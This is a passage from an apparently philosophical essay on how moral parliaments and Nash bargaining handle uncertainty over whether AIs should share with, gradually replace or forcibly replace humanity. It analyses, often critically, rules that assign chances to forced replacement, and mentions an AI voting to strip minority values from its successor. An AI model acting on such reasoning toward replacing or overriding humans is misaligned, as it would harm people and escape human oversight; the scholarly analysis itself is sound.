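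Conditional promises, which Heitzig and colleagues use in their 2024 paper, are more robust. Each voter says how many refusals they will tolerate before withdrawing their own support. If one of 100 delegates refuses, and the other 99 will support the shared future as long as fewer than ten refuse, it gets a 99% chance and the objector's favourite gets the remaining 1%. If all the totalists defected, the others would withdraw their support, but a handful could still defect without reaching the limit.

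It usually seems fair to assume that the delegates keep their promises, because they exist only in one person's head, and that person can carry out whatever they agreed. Newberry and Ord already stipulate what the delegates believe, which is stranger than stipulating that they keep their word. In the LessWrong discussion, a commenter suggests letting delegates sell their votes outright, so that nobody can go back on a trade.

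The assumption that promises bind does make the vote much less important, because the delegates settle everything in the negotiation and the vote only determines what each party can expect if the talks fail. Commenters in *Polymath-style attack on the Parliamentary Model for moral uncertainty* noticed this and proposed replacing the vote with a formal bargaining model, in which one of the theories' favourite options is chosen at random if the delegates fail to agree.

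### When the delegates don't know the rules

The refinement and the compromise over replacement both depend on the delegates' false belief that an option's chance of winning is proportional to its votes. In fact, the option with the most votes wins. The person-affecting delegates and the deontologists hold 60 seats between them, so if they knew this, they would vote for the human-only future, get a perfect score and offer the totalists nothing. Instead, they give away 99% of the universe's resources because they believe there is a 40% chance of forced replacement, when there is none.

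It's hard to see how someone who runs this model on themselves could be happy with that, since their deontological delegates made a concession because they were misled. A defender could reply that the pretence is only a way to give totalism influence in proportion to its credence, and that the result matters more than how the model reaches it. But then the defender needs another argument that this is the right amount of influence.

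In an online experiment by Heitzig and colleagues, where participants divided money by voting, people in the majority didn't want to give up their advantage either. A sizable fraction of participants preferred a method that used chance over ordinary plurality voting, but those in the majority strongly preferred majority methods.

The refinement can also select the option most delegates like least. In two rows of the table, two parties break the deal and forced replacement wins with 40 votes, although 60 delegates rank it last of the four options. The same can happen without any broken promises if deontologists who regard AI tools as persons put the shared future first and the delegates fail to reach a deal. Forced replacement then wins with 40 votes, against 35 for the shared future and 25 for the human-only future.

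If the 60 knew the real rule, they would unite behind one option. Because they believe in the lottery, they see less need to, since splitting their votes between two acceptable options wouldn't increase the chance of force in a lottery. One reply in the LessWrong discussion is to vote on two options at a time, or to use approval voting, in which delegates can support as many options as they like. Approval voting would help here, but pairwise votes have their own problem.

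### Majorities that go in circles

Newberry and Ord consider it a major theoretical defect of their model that its preferences can be cyclic. Voting theorists have known of this problem since Condorcet. Three options and three theories with equal credence are enough to produce it, as in the following example with replacement policies.

| | View 1 | View 2 | View 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best | Human-only | Shared | Gradual |
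| Second | Shared | Gradual | Human-only |
| Worst | Gradual | Human-only | Shared |

View 1 is a person-affecting view. View 2 values the welfare of AIs but also wants humanity to survive. View 3 objects above all to anyone living at the mercy of stronger beings, as humans would in a shared future. Otherwise, it prefers whichever population is happier.

A human-only future beats a shared one by two views to one, a shared future beats gradual replacement by two to one, and gradual replacement beats a human-only future by two to one. A person who votes on two options at a time therefore ends up with whichever option they left out of the first vote. If they start with human-only against shared, human-only wins and then loses to gradual replacement. If they start with shared against gradual, shared wins and then loses to human-only. A single vote on all three options is a three-way tie unless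 the delegates make a deal.

The illustrative theories don't produce a cycle. The person-affecting delegates and the deontologists rank the four futures in the same order and have 60% of the seats, so the human-only future beats each of the others in a straight vote. Someone who divides their credence among more views is less protected against cycles. Newberry and Ord think this defect is nearly unavoidable for a method that avoids fanaticism, and they cite a result by Nick Beckstead in support. They may be right, but the defect is serious when one of the votes might lead to human extinction.

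### Who sets the motions

The verdict also depends on which options are up for a vote, even those nobody ends up choosing. Suppose the only options are human-only and shared. The person-affecting delegates expect 0.96 from the lottery and the deontologists 0.98, so neither party has any reason to make a deal, and the human-only future wins by 60 to 40. If forced replacement is added, both have a good reason to agree to the shared future, and humans lose 99% of everything because of an option that no majority would ever choose.

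If the agenda includes gradual replacement but not forced replacement, the totalists' threat is milder. The person-affecting delegates then expect 0.92 without a deal and only 0.9 from the shared future, so they refuse. The deontologists expect 0.88 without a deal, so they would still gain from the shared future. If they join the totalists, the shared future wins by 75 votes to 25.

Ecoffet and Lehman found the same kind of effect when they added a "doomsday" button to their trolley problem. Neither theory ever favored pressing it. Yet under the rule that forced votes to reflect real preferences, adding the button often switched the agent from diverting the trolley to doing nothing. The utilitarian voter used so much of its influence opposing doomsday that it had less left to support diverting the trolley.

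Newberry and Ord say that common sense and the usual norms of decision theory should determine the motions. Bostrom admitted in a comment on his post that he and Ord had not defined a rule for the agenda. He also wanted to rule out blackmail by the delegates but had not fully specified what would count. Common sense is probably enough in most cases. On replacement, it could reasonably support either excluding the option of killing everyone, because it is too wicked to consider, or including it, because the reason for consulting totalism is to find out what it recommends, and excluding the option takes a side against totalism.

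Some motions could concern the parliament itself. In *Polymath-style attack on the Parliamentary Model for moral uncertainty*, a commenter who attended two AI workshops in Boston describes a problem that the groups there couldn't solve. An AI's values come from several value systems that vote, and the AI is about to build a more powerful successor. A majority can vote to leave the minority's values out of the successor, and the minority then loses its influence for good. Here, the 60 could move that future AIs should have no totalist values. Another commenter thinks the pretend lottery would help a little, because delegates who don't yet know which motions are coming might all agree never to vote for such an exclusion, but expects that some would refuse to sign if they saw a chance to shut out their opponents first.

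## Nash bargaining on replacement

Nash bargaining replaces the negotiation and the vote with a formula. The formula computes one answer from the scores and credences, so nobody has to guess what deal the delegates would reach or stipulate that they would keep it.

### The formula

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt give each option x the value

N(x) = (u₁(x) − d₁)^p₁ × (u₂(x) − d₂)^p₂ × … × (uₙ(x) − dₙ)^pₙ

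and the solution is the option with the highest N. Here u₁(x) is the choiceworthiness of x on the first theory, and d₁ is that theory's score for the disagreement point, the outcome if the theories reach no agreement. The difference between them is the theory's gain from the deal. The exponent p₁ is the credence in the theory. An option can also be a lottery, and then u₁(x) is its expected score. Any option that leaves a theory worse off than no agreement is out of the running.

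The disagreement point here is 0 on every theory, the score of that theory's worst future. No actual future is worst on all three theories at once, because the human-only future is worst for totalists and best for everyone else, so the point only serves as a baseline for measuring gains. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt call it the anti-utopia point and list several alternatives, which can change the verdict a good deal. With the baseline at 0, each gain is just the score, and the illustrative credences give

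N = T^0.4 × P^0.25 × D^0.35

where T, P and D are the scores on totalism, the person-affecting view and deontology.

The exponents determine how much each theory's losses lower N. Halving the totalist score multiplies N by 0.5^0.4, which is about 0.76, while halving the person-affecting score multiplies it by 0.84. Halving the score of a theory with 1% credence lowers N by only 0.7%. But if any theory's score is 0, N is 0, however small the credence in that theory.

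Multiplying the gains may look arbitrary, but the mathematician John Nash showed in 1950 that only one rule meets four conditions, which Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant (2025), in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, set out as follows:

- Stretching or shifting a bargainer's scale makes no difference to the result.
- No available alternative is better for one bargainer and at least as good for all the others.
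- Bargainers with the same scores and the same disagreement point do equally well.
- Removing an option that wouldn't have won doesn't change the winner.

Nash's version gives every bargainer the same weight. Using credences as exponents means dropping the third condition, since a theory with 40% credence should have more influence than one with 25%.

The fourth condition would have helped with the parliament's agenda problem, but it assumes a fixed disagreement point. A disagreement point made up of worst scores can change when the list of futures changes.

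### Two options

Suppose again that the only futures on offer are human-only and forced replacement, and let q be the chance of force in a lottery between them. The totalist's expected score is q, and the other two theories' expected scores are both 1 − q, so

N = q^0.4 × (1 − q)^0.25 × (1 − q)^0.35 = q^0.4 × (1 − q)^0.6.

The logarithm of N is highest where N is, and its derivative is easy to set to zero:

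0.4/q − 0.6/(1 − q) = 0, so q = 0.4.

The Nash solution is a lottery with a 40% chance of killing or overriding everyone who objects. Proportional chances voting gave the same odds, as follows from Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's Proposition 1. When two theories disagree about two options and the disagreement point is the anti-utopia point, the Nash solution is always the random dictator lottery. There are three theories here, but the person-affecting view and deontology score the two options identically, so they count as one theory with 60% credence.

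| Chance of forced replacement | N |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0 |
| 1% | 0.158 |
| 10% | 0.374 |
| 40% | 0.510 |
| 90% | 0.241 |
| 100% | 0 |

The table has alarming implications. Certainty of leaving humanity alone has an N of 0, the same as certainty of forced replacement, because totalism gains nothing from it. A 90% chance of force therefore ranks above no chance at all. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt also prove that N rises steadily as the chance of force approaches the random dictator's odds from either side, so if someone capped that chance at 10%, the rule would use the full 10%.

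Forbidding lotteries doesn't help, because the two remaining options both have an N of 0 and the formula can't rank one above the other.

Kaczmarek and colleagues face the same problem in a smaller case. A trolley will kill two strangers unless you push George, a man with a heavy backpack, into its path. You have 10% credence in a theory that tells you to push him and 90% in one that forbids it. In their version of Nash bargaining, when the options are indivisible, a lottery gives each theory a chance to decide. The two theories have no deal to make, so George has a 10% chance of dying. One of the three authors finds this plausible, and another finds it wildly unattractive.

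They therefore offer a second version, in which the bargainers negotiate as if the lottery were real, but the person then takes the option with the highest probability. George lives, and on the replacement question the person chooses the human-only future. These results are much more sensible, but the method relies on the same pretence as the refined moral parliament and fails in the same way if totalism has a majority.

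### Four options

Adding the shared future and gradual replacement as options changes the result completely. The table below includes the lottery from the two-option case and the deal that was hard to dismiss in the parliament, which amounted to a 59% chance of the human-only future and a 41% chance of the shared one.

| Option | Totalism | Person-affecting | Deontology | N |
|---|---|---|---|---|
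| Human-only | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Shared | 0.99 | 0.9 | 0.95 | 0.953 |
| Gradual replacement | 0.999 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.834 |
| Forced replacement | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 40% forced, 60% human-only | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.510 |
| 59% human-only, 41% shared | 0.406 | 0.959 | 0.980 | 0.685 |

The shared future has the highest N by a clear margin. The 59/41 deal has a much lower N because N depends on the proportional change in each theory's score. Moving from the shared future to the 59/41 deal cuts the totalist score by 59%, while the other two theories' scores rise by only about 7% and 3%.

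There are infinitely many lotteries, so a table can't show that none of them does better. A short argument can. For any lottery y, divide its score on each theory by the shared future's score on that theory. The ratio N(y)/N(shared) is the weighted geometric mean of these three fractions, and a weighted geometric mean is never larger than the ordinary weighted average of the same numbers. So if the average is below 1, y has a lower N than the shared future. For the three other futures, the averages are:

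- Human-only: 0.4 × 0/0.99 + 0.25 × 1/0.9 + 0.35 × 1/0.95 = 0.646
- Gradual replacement: 0.4 × 0.999/0.99 + 0.25 × 0.8/0.9 + 0.35 × 0.7/0.95 = 0.884
- Forced replacement: 0.4 × 1/0.99 + 0 + 0 = 0.404

The shared future's average is 1. A lottery's expected scores are averages of the scores of the futures in it, weighted by their chances, so the lottery's average is the same weighted average of those futures' averages. Any lottery that gives some chance to another future therefore has an average below 1 and loses to the shared future.

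This result holds even if the scores are somewhat off. Suppose the shared future scored lower under both the person-affecting view and deontology, to reflect less confidence in the AIs' guarantees. The solution would still be a certain shared future until that score fell to about 0.75, below which it would include some chance of gradual replacement. If a score of 0.9 stands for a 10% chance that the guarantees fail, 0.75 stands for a 25% chance. The 0.953 is therefore unreliable for anyone who thinks the chance that stronger beings will break their promises is above 25%.

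### Why splitting a theory makes no difference

Splitting a theory into identical copies doesn't change the Nash rule's answer, though it can change the answer "my favourite theory" gives. If someone splits totalism at 40% into two copies at 15% and 25%, the copies contribute T^0.15 × T^0.25 = T^0.4, the same as before. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt call this clone independence.

The copies do have to be identical. Suppose a person discovers that 5 of their 40 points of credence in totalism belong to a view on which more human welfare is better and AI welfare counts for nothing. This view gives the human-only future 1, the shared future 0.01, since humans keep 1% of resources, and both kinds of replacement 0. The solution then changes from the sure shared future to a lottery with about a 13% chance of the human-only future and an 87% chance of the shared one. This seems reasonable, as the new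 view disagrees with ordinary totalism about almost everything at stake. But it means that how a person sorts their beliefs into theories still matters whenever the sorting reveals a disagreement.

### Why the theories need no common scale

A totalist could measure outcomes in lives, with 10³⁸ of them at stake each century, instead of on a scale from 0 to 1. Multiplying every totalist score by some number c multiplies N by c^0.4 for every option, so the ranking stays the same. Moving the totalist's zero also changes nothing, because the formula uses only differences from the disagreement point. Kaczmarek and colleagues run the same check on a choice between charities, multiplying one theory's scores by ten. They see the result as a protection against fanaticism, since a theory can't gain influence just by having larger numbers.

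Expected choiceworthiness has no such protection. Let c be how much the gap between the best and worst futures matters on totalism, compared with the same gap on the other two theories. With the illustrative scores and credences, the highest average goes to:

| Size of totalism's stakes (c) | Winner by expected choiceworthiness |
|---|---|
| Below about 0.11 | Human-only |
| About 0.11 to 31 | Shared |
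| About 31 to 1,110 | Gradual replacement |
| Above about 1,110 | Forced replacement |

A totalist impressed by the size of the future would say c is far above 1,110. Someone who accepts that and maximises expected choiceworthiness with the illustrative 40% credence in totalism would have to favor killing people. The Nash rule selects the shared future for any value of c.

A defender of expected choiceworthiness could object that a good method should give totalism more influence if more really is at stake on it, and that the Nash rule fails to do so. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt reply in part that the Nash rule does respond to stakes within a theory, meaning how much a choice matters on that theory compared with other choices. But it can do this only when a compromise is available or when the theories bargain over several issues at once.

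### Options that nobody finds terrible

The Nash rule favors options that do fairly well on every theory. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's Example 4 has two theories and three options. Option A scores 1 on the first theory and 0 on the second, C scores 0 on the first and 1 on the second, and B scores 0.7 on both. The rule selects B whenever the credence in the first theory is between 30% and 70%. Outside that range, it selects a lottery between B and the option that scores highest on the more likely theory.

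The shared future is a much better compromise than B, so it wins over a much wider range of credences. If credences in the person-affecting view and deontology stay in the ratio 25:35, it wins with certainty whenever credence in totalism is between about 7% and 96%.

Ordinary people seem to like this feature of the rule. Moore, Choi and Levine (2024), in *Intuitions of Compromise*, asked participants to imagine that their local health department wanted feedback on three proposals that would each affect three equally large groups. In one scenario, a proposal cut the cost of a medical visit by $1 for one group and by $101 for each of the other two. Another cut it by $51 for everybody. The first proposal has the larger total ($203 against $153), but the second has a product about thirteen times as large. When the total and the product favored different proposals, participants strongly preferred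 the one with the larger product as the "best compromise".

This is some evidence that the Nash product matches people's idea of a good compromise, but it is weaker evidence about moral uncertainty, because the participants were dividing benefits between groups of people. A group that gets $1 while others get $101 has grounds to complain of unfairness, but a moral theory in the same position does not. Moore and colleagues also offered only sure outcomes, so they didn't test whether people would accept the Nash rule's lotteries.

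### A sure split and a coin flip

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's most interesting objection is that the rule doesn't favor compromise in quite the way it seems to. They imagine James, who has a fixed sum to give away and can't decide between a charity that fights poverty and one that helps animals. The first does far more good per dollar under one of his moral theories, and the second does under the other. Many people in this position want to split the money.

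If the good done is proportional to the money spent, then under expected choiceworthiness James should give everything to one charity, unless the two charities tie, in which case any division is equally good. The Nash rule supports splitting the money in proportion to his credences. But under that rule, a 60/40 split is exactly as good as tossing a 60/40 coin to decide which charity gets everything, because each theory's expected score is the same either way. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt doubt that people who want to split the money would be equally happy to toss the coin.

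We can see where this comes from by taking the logarithm of N:

ln N = 0.4 × ln T + 0.25 × ln P + 0.35 × ln D.

The scores T, P and D are already averages over what might happen in the world, so the rule is risk-neutral about what happens to people. The logarithm is applied after this averaging. Because it flattens out as scores rise, a high score on one theory can't fully make up for a low score on another, which makes the rule risk-averse about which theory is true.

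This is odd in the case of James, but it is much worse when the coin toss decides whether everyone dies. Suppose someone has 50% credence in totalism and 50% in deontology, and must choose between the human-only future and forced replacement. With both theories on the 0 to 1 scale, expected choiceworthiness gives 0.5 to each option and to a coin toss between them. The Nash rule gives the coin toss 0.5 and each sure option 0. In Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's terms, the coin toss is "morally safe" because it does moderately well on both theories, and letting humanity live is morally risky because totalism might be true. Aversion to moral risk therefore leads the person to gamble with the lives of eight billion people, even though letting humanity live has the same expected choiceworthiness.

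With all four futures available, the problem mostly disappears, because the shared future scores higher on N than any gamble. But some of it remains inside the scores. Suppose there are two versions of the shared future. In one, the guarantees are certain to hold, but people suffer a lasting loss that a person-affecting theorist considers a tenth as bad as forced replacement. In the other, there is a 10% chance that the AIs break the agreement and kill everybody, and otherwise people lose nothing. The person-affecting score is 0.9 in both, so if the other scores also match, the Nash rule and expected choiceworthiness both rank the versions as equally good.

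One defence of this is that the scores come from believers' own attitudes to gambles. If believers in every theory are indifferent between the sure loss and the gamble, it's hard to see whose objection the rule should reflect. This defence is right as far as it goes, and someone horrified by the gamble should give it a lower score.

That fix works only if believers weigh risks by expected score. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt assume that all the theories do, but admit that some don't, such as theories that judge a gamble by its worst possible result. They call this awkward and don't know how to adapt bargaining theory to avoid it. A deontologist who thinks it wrong to expose people to any serious risk of being killed without their consent may not assign the gamble any score between 0 and 1.

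Preferring the coin toss also violates Independence, a standard axiom of decision theory, which implies that a lottery between two equally good options is no better than either one. The Nash rule ranks human-only and forced replacement equally, with an N of 0 each, but ranks the 40/60 lottery above both. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt don't count this as an objection in itself, because any rule that really differs from expected choiceworthiness has to violate some axiom of this kind.

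### Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's verdict

Their 2019 draft compares the Nash rule mainly with the version of expected choiceworthiness that first rescales each theory's scores to the same spread, measured by the range or the standard deviation. The draft tentatively concludes that this version is better, because of how the Nash rule handles coin flips and because its verdict can change depending on whether a person treats two decisions separately or as one.

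The illustrative scores already have the same range, so the range-matched average and the Nash rule are easy to compare on replacement. With four options, both select the shared future, as does an average that matches standard deviations instead. The range-matched average selects it at credences in totalism from about 7% to about 95%, almost the same interval as under the Nash rule.

The average and the Nash rule give different results when there are only two options. The average is 0.6 for human-only and 0.4 for forced replacement, so choosing the option with the higher average guarantees that humanity survives, whereas the Nash rule gives a 40% chance of forced replacement. This supports the draft's verdict for the illustrative credences, but not in general. At 51% credence in totalism, the average makes forced replacement certain, while the Nash rule still gives humanity a 49% chance of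 survival.

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's published article is more favorable to bargaining than their draft. Kaczmarek and colleagues quote its conclusion that the bargaining approach isn't obviously superior to expected choiceworthiness but "neither is it clearly inferior". The Global Priorities Institute's page for the paper marks it as published but still shows the draft's abstract, so readers who look only there will see the more negative verdict.

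The 2019 draft says the most plausible reason to resist its conclusion is that the Nash rule is somewhat less prone to fanaticism. On replacement, this is a strong reason to prefer the Nash rule to an average that takes totalism's 10³⁸ lives at face value, but no reason to prefer it to the range-matched average. At 1% credence in totalism, the range-matched average selects the human-only future with certainty, while the Nash rule gives a 14% chance that AIs get 99% of everything.

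## What happens if the theories do not agree

The Nash formula measures each theory's gain from a baseline, called the disagreement point, which the calculations so far set at 0 for every theory. If two people fail to agree on the price of a house, the seller keeps the house and the buyer keeps the money, so the baseline is a fact. Nothing comparable happens when moral theories fail to agree inside one person's head. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt admit that bargaining is only a metaphor here, and say the task is to choose whichever disagreement point makes the method work well. This is risky on a question like replacement, because people could choose the disagreement point that gives the verdict they already wanted.

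If the theories do not agree, the outcome in Nash bargaining could be that each theory gets its worst score, that a random dictator lottery picks one theory to decide, or that a default from outside the model applies, such as doing nothing. Doing nothing could mean that humanity carries on as before, or that other people replace it.

| If there is no agreement | Totalism | Person-affecting | Deontology | Nash solution |
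|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst scores | 0 | 0 | 0 | Shared |
| Random dictator | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.6 | Shared |
| Humanity carries on | 0 | 1 | 1 | Human-only |
| Forced replacement | 1 | 0 | 0 | Forced replacement |

The scores and credences are the same in all four rows, and only the default differs.

### Worst scores and random dictator

The worst scores depend on which options are on the list, including options nobody would choose. In the choice between the human-only future and forced replacement, the Nash rule gave force a 40% chance. If we add a third future in which humans and AIs all live in misery, and it scores −1 on every theory, the baseline falls to −1 and the chance of force falls to 20%. If it scored −2, the chance would be zero.

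Greaves and Cotton-Barratt think such options shouldn't matter. In their example, Abdullah hands out grants and receives an application to inject rats with an enormous number of randomly selected chemicals in the hope of curing migraine. He should choose among the other applications as if this one had never arrived. They suggest taking the worst scores only from the Pareto frontier, the set of options that can't be improved for one theory without making things worse for another. All four futures are on the frontier, so the baseline for replacement stays at 0.

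Even with this repair, the verdict can change when the frontier changes. If forced replacement is removed from the list, the baseline rises to 0 for totalism, 0.8 for the person-affecting view and 0.7 for deontology, and the shared future still wins. If gradual replacement is removed too, the solution becomes a lottery with a 40% chance of the shared future and a 60% chance of the human-only one.

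The random dictator lottery is the same fallback that the delegates face under proportional chances voting. Relative to that fallback, the shared future gains 0.59 for totalism, 0.3 for the person-affecting view and 0.35 for deontology. Gradual replacement gains slightly more for totalism (0.599), but only 0.2 for the person-affecting view and 0.1 for deontology. No lottery does better than choosing the shared future with certainty.

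Kaczmarek and colleagues propose a different default, in which each theory is given a share of the person's resources proportional to their credence in it. Applied to space, this would let the totalists fill 40% with AIs and leave 60% for humans. People who hardly care about distant galaxies would score that about the same as the shared future, so they would have almost no reason to give up the other 59%.

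### Vetoes

If the default is that humanity carries on, the person-affecting view and deontology already have a perfect score, so any change makes them worse off. The rule excludes any option that leaves a theory worse off than no agreement, so only the human-only future remains. If the default is forced replacement, totalism has the perfect score. Its delegates can then reject the shared future because it lowers totalism's score by 0.01, even though it would raise the other two theories' scores by 0.9 and 0.95.

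If the theories do not agree, a person must choose the default, whatever their credences. Someone who is 99% sure of totalism and 1% sure of deontology would still have to choose the human-only future if that were the default. Likewise, if the default were that nobody exists, even a small credence in antinatalism, the view that creating people wrongs them, would block every future with people in it.

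In ordinary bargaining, it makes sense to exclude options that leave someone worse off, since people can walk away from a deal that harms them. A moral theory can't walk away, so it's hard to see why it should have a veto.

A defender of the human-only default could say that doing nothing should be the starting point because we are less responsible for what we allow than for what we do. Many deontologists believe this but totalists deny it, so building it into the starting point favors some theories over others before the bargaining begins.

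Totalism's veto under the forced default depends on the assumption that an uncontrolled AI takeover would certainly produce a flourishing AI civilisation. A totalist would score a takeover at about 0 if it destroyed everything or left only machines that feel nothing. If the chance of such an outcome is at least 4%, the Nash rule selects the shared future with certainty.

### A race as the default

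A more realistic default lies between these extremes. Without an agreement, companies and governments may race to build more powerful AI, with probability r that it replaces humanity by force and probability 1 − r that the future is human-only. The expected utility without a deal is then r for totalism and 1 − r for each of the other two theories.

| Chance of force without a deal (r) | Nash solution |
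|---|---|
| 1% | 6% shared, 94% human-only |
| 5% | 29% shared, 71% human-only |
| 10% | 58% shared, 42% human-only |
| About 17% to 96% | Shared |
| 97% | 43% shared, 57% gradual replacement |
| 98% | Gradual replacement |

When the risk is below 17%, each additional percentage point adds about 5.8 points to the chance of the shared future. The increase is linear because, at these levels, the gains available to all three theories grow in proportion to r.

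The protective theories (the person-affecting view and deontology) concede more as r rises because their fallback gets worse. For example, a deal could guarantee a shared future, or it could shift ten percentage points of probability to a human-only one. At an r of 12%, the person-affecting view expects 0.88 without a deal, so it gains only 0.02 from a guaranteed shared future. The shift raises that gain to 0.03, an increase of half, and cuts totalism's gain by 11%. The formula compares proportional changes, so it favors the shift. At an r of 50%, the same shift raises the person-affecting view's gain only from 0.40 to 0.41 and cuts totalism's by 20%, so the formula favors the guaranteed shared future.

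Theories that disagree can have good reason to compromise when the default outcome is bad for both. In a case from Kaczmarek and colleagues, Jane is torn between total utilitarianism, which tells her to fund a fertility programme, and antinatalism, which tells her to fund contraception. If each theory spends half her money, the two programmes cancel out. Both theories would rather buy bed nets against malaria than achieve nothing, so they agree to do that. John (2025) applies similar reasoning to real people in *Deep Democracy as a promising target for positive AGI futures*. He argues against simply building an AI that shares your own values, partly because many people trying this would end up in a race to the bottom.

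But the race default makes a person's moral verdict depend on how powerful and reckless other people are. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Gains from Trade through Compromise* reports the political scientist James Fearon's observation that two well-informed states should always prefer negotiating to fighting, and should settle on a split that roughly matches each side's probability of winning. This may be sensible advice for states, but applied to replacement, it means that r rises whenever AI developers become more careless. The person then concedes more to totalism, even though totalism is no more likely to be true.

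The verdict can also change over time. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* notes that the outcome of any bargain depends on what would happen without one, which can vary. If a treaty lowered r from 50% to 5%, the verdict would change from a guaranteed shared future to a 71% chance of a human-only one. Totalist delegates would do better to bargain before such a treaty, and the others after it.

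The race default makes the most sense for someone whose decision could stop the race, such as a government negotiating that treaty. An ordinary person who refuses every compromise has almost no effect on r.

### How a theory with 1% credence can win

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt worked out when the Nash rule lets a very unlikely theory decide. Suppose theory 1 has the higher credence and prefers option a₁, theory 2 has the lower credence and prefers a₂, and these are the only options apart from lotteries between them. The rule selects a₂ with certainty if

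p₂/p₁ > [(u₁(a₁) − u₁(a₂)) / (u₁(a₂) − u₁(d))] × [(u₂(a₂) − u₂(d)) / (u₂(a₂) − u₂(a₁))].

The left side is the ratio of the credences. The first bracket compares theory 1's loss from giving in with how much worse disagreement would be than giving in. The second compares theory 2's gain over disagreement with its gain over a₁.

Let theory 1 be deontology, with 99% credence, which scores the human-only future 1 and forced replacement 0. Let theory 2 be totalism, with 1% credence, which scores them 0 and 1. Suppose disagreement is no worse than the human-only future for totalism, but deontology scores it −M. The second bracket is then 1, the first is 1/M, and the condition becomes 1/99 > 1/M, so if M exceeds 99, forced replacement is certain.

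The chance of force rises steadily until then.

| Disagreement on deontology's scale | Chance of forced replacement |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1% |
| −9 | 10% |
| −49 | 50% |
| −99 or lower | 100% |

If disagreement is valued at −99, the gap between it and forced replacement is 99 times the gap between forced replacement and the human-only future. A believer would be indifferent between certain replacement and a gamble with a 1% chance of the disagreement outcome and a 99% chance of the human-only future. Forced replacement already includes being killed, so the disagreement outcome would have to be much worse than that. Keeping everyone alive in permanent agony might be bad enough.

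Greaves and Cotton-Barratt say this result is unsurprising, because theory 1 "has a very weak bargaining position", but that this won't reassure anyone who objects to fanaticism. They also think it is unclear whether real cases meet the condition, since that depends on the choice of disagreement point. If the disagreement point is each theory's worst score on the Pareto frontier, deontology's score there is 0 and the chance of force is only 1%, which is still far too high for most people.

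The shared future makes this much less dangerous, but it also makes it easier to reach an outcome that is nearly ideal under totalism. With all four futures available, 1% credence in totalism and a baseline of 0, AIs have a 14% chance of getting 99% of resources. That chance rises to 100% if disagreement scores about −6 or lower on both protective theories.

An unlikely theory can also win because its fallback is good. In a race with an r of 50%, totalism's expected value without a deal is 0.5, and the Nash rule excludes any deal that gives it less. The shared future must therefore have a chance of at least 50.5%, however small the credence in totalism. At 1% credence, the chance is about 57%. Here the Nash rule seems no less fanatical than the methods it was supposed to improve on.

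### Threats

A default that is bad for others can strengthen a theory's position, so its delegates have a motive to make the default worse. John Nash included such threats in his bargaining theory in 1953. In his model, as *Equilibrium and Infeasibility* (2026) describes it, each player first chooses a threat and then, knowing both threats, demands a certain amount of utility. If the demands are incompatible, the players carry out their threats.

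Suppose only the human-only future and forced replacement are available, and the random dictator lottery is the default. The Nash solution is then a 40% chance of force. Suppose the totalists then announce that, if the talks fail and they win the lottery, they will torment people before replacing them. That outcome scores 0.9 under totalism, because the torment would waste some resources, and −1 under the other theories. The expected score of the default falls from 0.4 to 0.36 for totalism and from 0.6 to 0.2 for the other theories, and the Nash solution rises to a 54% chance of force.

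The same threat achieves nothing when the shared future is available, because totalism already gets 0.99 from that future. A threat could gain it at most another 0.01, and the formula would have to take much more than that from the other theories. A good compromise therefore protects against threats as well as force.

Allowing threats gives an advantage to theories that permit them. In bargaining over replacement, a deontologist would probably think it wrong to threaten anyone with torture, while a totalist has no objection in principle if the threat leads to more welfare overall. Forethought suggests that people with the correct moral view may be less willing to threaten others, and so could lose most of their resources to extortion even if nobody ever carries out a threat.

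Diffractor's *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions?? (3/2)* discusses a rule under which each side's fallback is the action that maximises its own payoff minus the other side's. If you gain an action that you don't care about but the other player would pay $1,000 to avoid, you can demand $500 for not taking it. Everyone then has an incentive to invent nastier ways of hurting people.

Diffractor's proposed fix is to accept a fallback only if each side would choose it as its best response after the talks failed. In many situations several fallbacks pass this test, and Diffractor has no principled way to choose between them. A commenter on the post suggests using whatever actually happens when bargaining breaks down, but adds that nobody observes the conflicts that agreement prevents.

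The repair rules out the threat of torture, because totalists would do better without it. It doesn't rule out forced replacement, which totalists sincerely prefer on the illustrative scores. However, if force adds more than 0.1 percentage points to the risk of losing everything, a totalist should prefer gradual replacement. If the totalist delegates are careful about this risk and choose gradual replacement in the random dictator lottery, the baseline is 0.92 for the person-affecting view and 0.88 for deontology. The bargaining solution then changes from a certain shared future to a 64% chance of a shared future and a 36% chance that humanity keeps everything.

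There is a simpler reason to ban threats. People give in to threats to avoid having them carried out. But whether totalist delegates would torture people after losing an imaginary negotiation has no bearing on whether totalism is true, so it shouldn't affect what a person decides. The same argument casts doubt on the race default, which also gives totalism influence for reasons unrelated to its plausibility. Unlike the torture, though, a race might really happen, and all three theories give reasons to avoid one.

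### Agreeing without settling the default

Another approach tries to avoid the dispute over the default. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, study deals that leave every player better off however the original game would have gone. Their example is a version of Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and each can dare or swerve. If both dare, each gets −9. If only one dares, that driver gets 5 and the other gets 1. If both swerve, each gets 3.

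The players agree to play a substitute game and to act on its result. Every payoff v becomes 0.5v + 2.5, so each player gets −2 instead of −9 in a crash, a player who swerves alone gets 3 instead of 1, and nobody does worse. Since the substitute has the same strategic structure, the players should expect to play it the same way, so they don't have to agree on who would have swerved.

A deal that rescales the theories' scores can't help much with replacement, because it can't change the scores of an outcome on the Pareto frontier. Raising such an outcome's score for one theory would lower it for another. The human-only future and forced replacement are both on the frontier, with different scores on every theory, and a rescaling that leaves two different scores unchanged must leave all scores unchanged. So if both are possible defaults, no such deal exists. Sauerberg and Oesterheld show that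 side payments can make more deals possible, but moral theories have nothing to exchange unless the person is also deciding other questions.

If the default is a race whose odds are the same for all three theories, the Nash rule doesn't require a precise estimate of those odds. The shared future is better than the race for the person-affecting view if the chance of forced replacement, r, is above 10%, for deontology if r is above 5%, and for totalism if r is below 99%. Someone who thinks r is somewhere between 20% and 90% gets the same answer from the Nash rule whatever the exact figure.

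## How much the question matters to each theory

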